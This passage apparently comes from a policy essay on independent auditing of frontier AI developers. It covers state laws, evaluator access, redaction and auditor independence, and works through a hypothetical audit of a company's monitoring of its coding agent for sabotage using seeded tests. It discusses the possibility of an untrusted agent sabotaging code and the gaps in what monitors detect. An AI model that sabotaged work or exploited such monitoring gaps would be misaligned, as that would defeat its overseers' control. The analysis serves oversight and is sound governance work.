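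Brundage and colleagues had already noted that existing rules contain few substantive standards for an auditor to apply. They mention a proposal for governments to set a level of risk that developers must stay below and let private institutions work out how. Until something like that exists, the Illinois audit will be much better at detecting when developers break their commitments than when those commitments are too weak.

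The Illinois act still goes further than the laws it most resembles. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modeled on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those laws, like parts of the EU's AI Act, rely on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says Illinois adds independent verification.

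The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must also assign responsibility for assurance of their own risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but insiders may do the checking. Illinois does nearly the reverse, in that an outsider must check the organization, but the developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

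### Access and independence

Embedded assessments are voluntary, so evaluators have to negotiate the access and independence that a law might guarantee. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a developer that refused a further request would have to give its reasons. The developer would also promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. If evaluators thought the developer had responded badly to a serious finding, they could take the matter to its board and, in extreme cases, to a government body.

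The AI Evaluator Forum proposed similar terms in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

1. independent evaluators with full editorial control;
2. several evaluation organizations with different expertise;
3. openness about methods, findings and access;
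4. protection from retaliation;
5. access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

The letter also calls for evaluators to be able to share how their conclusions differ, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Sharing differences would be especially useful for judging effectiveness, because two competent teams could disagree about how realistic the same seeded tests are.

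Under any of these arrangements, it is hard to pay auditors without compromising their independence. Illinois bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule insufficient because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, and there are few frontier developers to add as clients. Brundage and colleagues want payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the company they audit, and hoped to see progress by the end of 2026.

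Even an independent evaluator with excellent access may learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Access gives evaluators the opportunity to gather evidence, but they also need a specific claim, a test that the claim could fail, and enough time to run it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but Charnock and colleagues report that it took six, partly because the investigators had to address limitations in early versions of their report. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

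Auditors still need access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds it without adequate justification, as financial auditors may already do.

### What the public gets to read

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have little means of checking METR's conclusion.

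That assessment was about the speed of research, but the same problem is likely to arise with safeguards. The most informative evidence about a monitor is often what it misses, and a company has a legitimate reason to keep that secret.

The terms of earlier work also gave developers considerable power over publication. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, except the agreed description of its scope and terms. Another METR report, which covered several developers, left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A developer could even negotiate an exit clause that lets it block the findings altogether. More companies might then agree to take part, but the public might learn only that an assessment had occurred.

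OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling separate commitments under a White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. An auditor asked whether OpenAI had kept its word would first have to establish which commitment to check. Compliance with the signed agreements would be the easiest to test, because employees have different levels of access and Altman's pledge doesn't specify which level it means.

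### Box-ticking and stale audits

Critics of auditing have two good objections, and Brundage and colleagues raise both. One is that audits turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to pursue it and neglect what it was supposed to measure. If Calderbrook's auditor always checks that staff closed alerts within one working day, staff can satisfy the auditor with a perfect log by closing alerts without reading them.

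Auditors are harder to satisfy in this way if they can choose their own tests and change the scope during the audit. Calderbrook's auditor might pick 20 closed alerts and ask the people who closed them to explain why. But if auditors have too much freedom, they become hard to compare and companies can shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lasting general goals, flexible methods, and a public body that inspects the auditors. They also suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. Calderbrook's auditor could repeat a fixed set of checks every year, add several unannounced ones, and write down the pass marks for both in advance.

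The other objection is that audits become outdated. Suppose an auditor examines a developer's conduct during 2028 and the report comes out in April 2029. At one major release every 110 days, the developer will have released about four models since the start of 2028. The report may be accurate about all of 2028, but a customer may learn little from it about the model in use when it comes out.

The simplest remedy is an expiry condition. The auditor lists what each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the monitoring setup, and the conclusion lapses when one of those changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes are large enough to matter. Every conclusion would lapse within a week if all software updates counted, and few would ever lapse if the developer decided which changes did.

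Giving each finding its own expiry condition would help. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. A finding about who can halt the agent might last a year. A finding about coverage might last until someone gives the agent a new channel, and a detection rate might last only until the agent or the monitor changes.

Auditors can also return after important changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major gain in capability, new tools for agents, a change to the monitoring, or a serious incident. Many of these are visible only inside the developer, so auditors rely on it to report them. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, which could be half the time until the next major release.

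That is a strong argument for continuous assessment, which Charnock and colleagues recommend. US nuclear regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised outside reviewers ongoing access. Resident evaluators can see a change as it happens and check whether a repair still works a month later. They may also grow too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having evaluators who aren't embedded review their findings. Continuous assessment costs more than an annual visit, and someone must still sign a dated conclusion that others can rely on.

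### Two draft conclusions

An auditor could sign the following conclusion about Calderbrook's monitoring in June:

> In June, Calderbrook released the output of 600 of its coding agent's 40,000 sessions without a completed review, so it did not meet its requirement to review every session. Its staff escalated 270 of 300 seeded tests, which covered 30 kinds of sabotage. The auditor relied on a log that Calderbrook's infrastructure team keeps and did not test for deliberate deception by the company. The test result lapses when Calderbrook changes the agent or the monitor.

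The auditor could not sign this one:

> Calderbrook has effective controls over its coding agent. Its monitoring would detect sabotage by an untrusted model, and customers can rely on the software the agent writes.

The conclusion the auditor can sign is mostly bad news, but a customer could use it. It identifies a failure for Calderbrook to explain, describes a test that others can criticize, and states what the auditor took on trust.

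The evidence supports none of the other draft, which is shorter and more reassuring. Calderbrook broke its own rule 600 times in June, so the auditor can't call the control effective. The promise to detect sabotage has no detection rate, time limit or expiry date. Whether customers can rely on the software also depends on things the auditor didn't examine, such as whether the agent could do damage by another route.

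If Calderbrook had reviewed all 40,000 sessions and its staff had escalated all 300 tests, the auditor could have reported both results. It still could not have concluded that the monitoring would detect real sabotage, because real sabotage may not resemble the tests.
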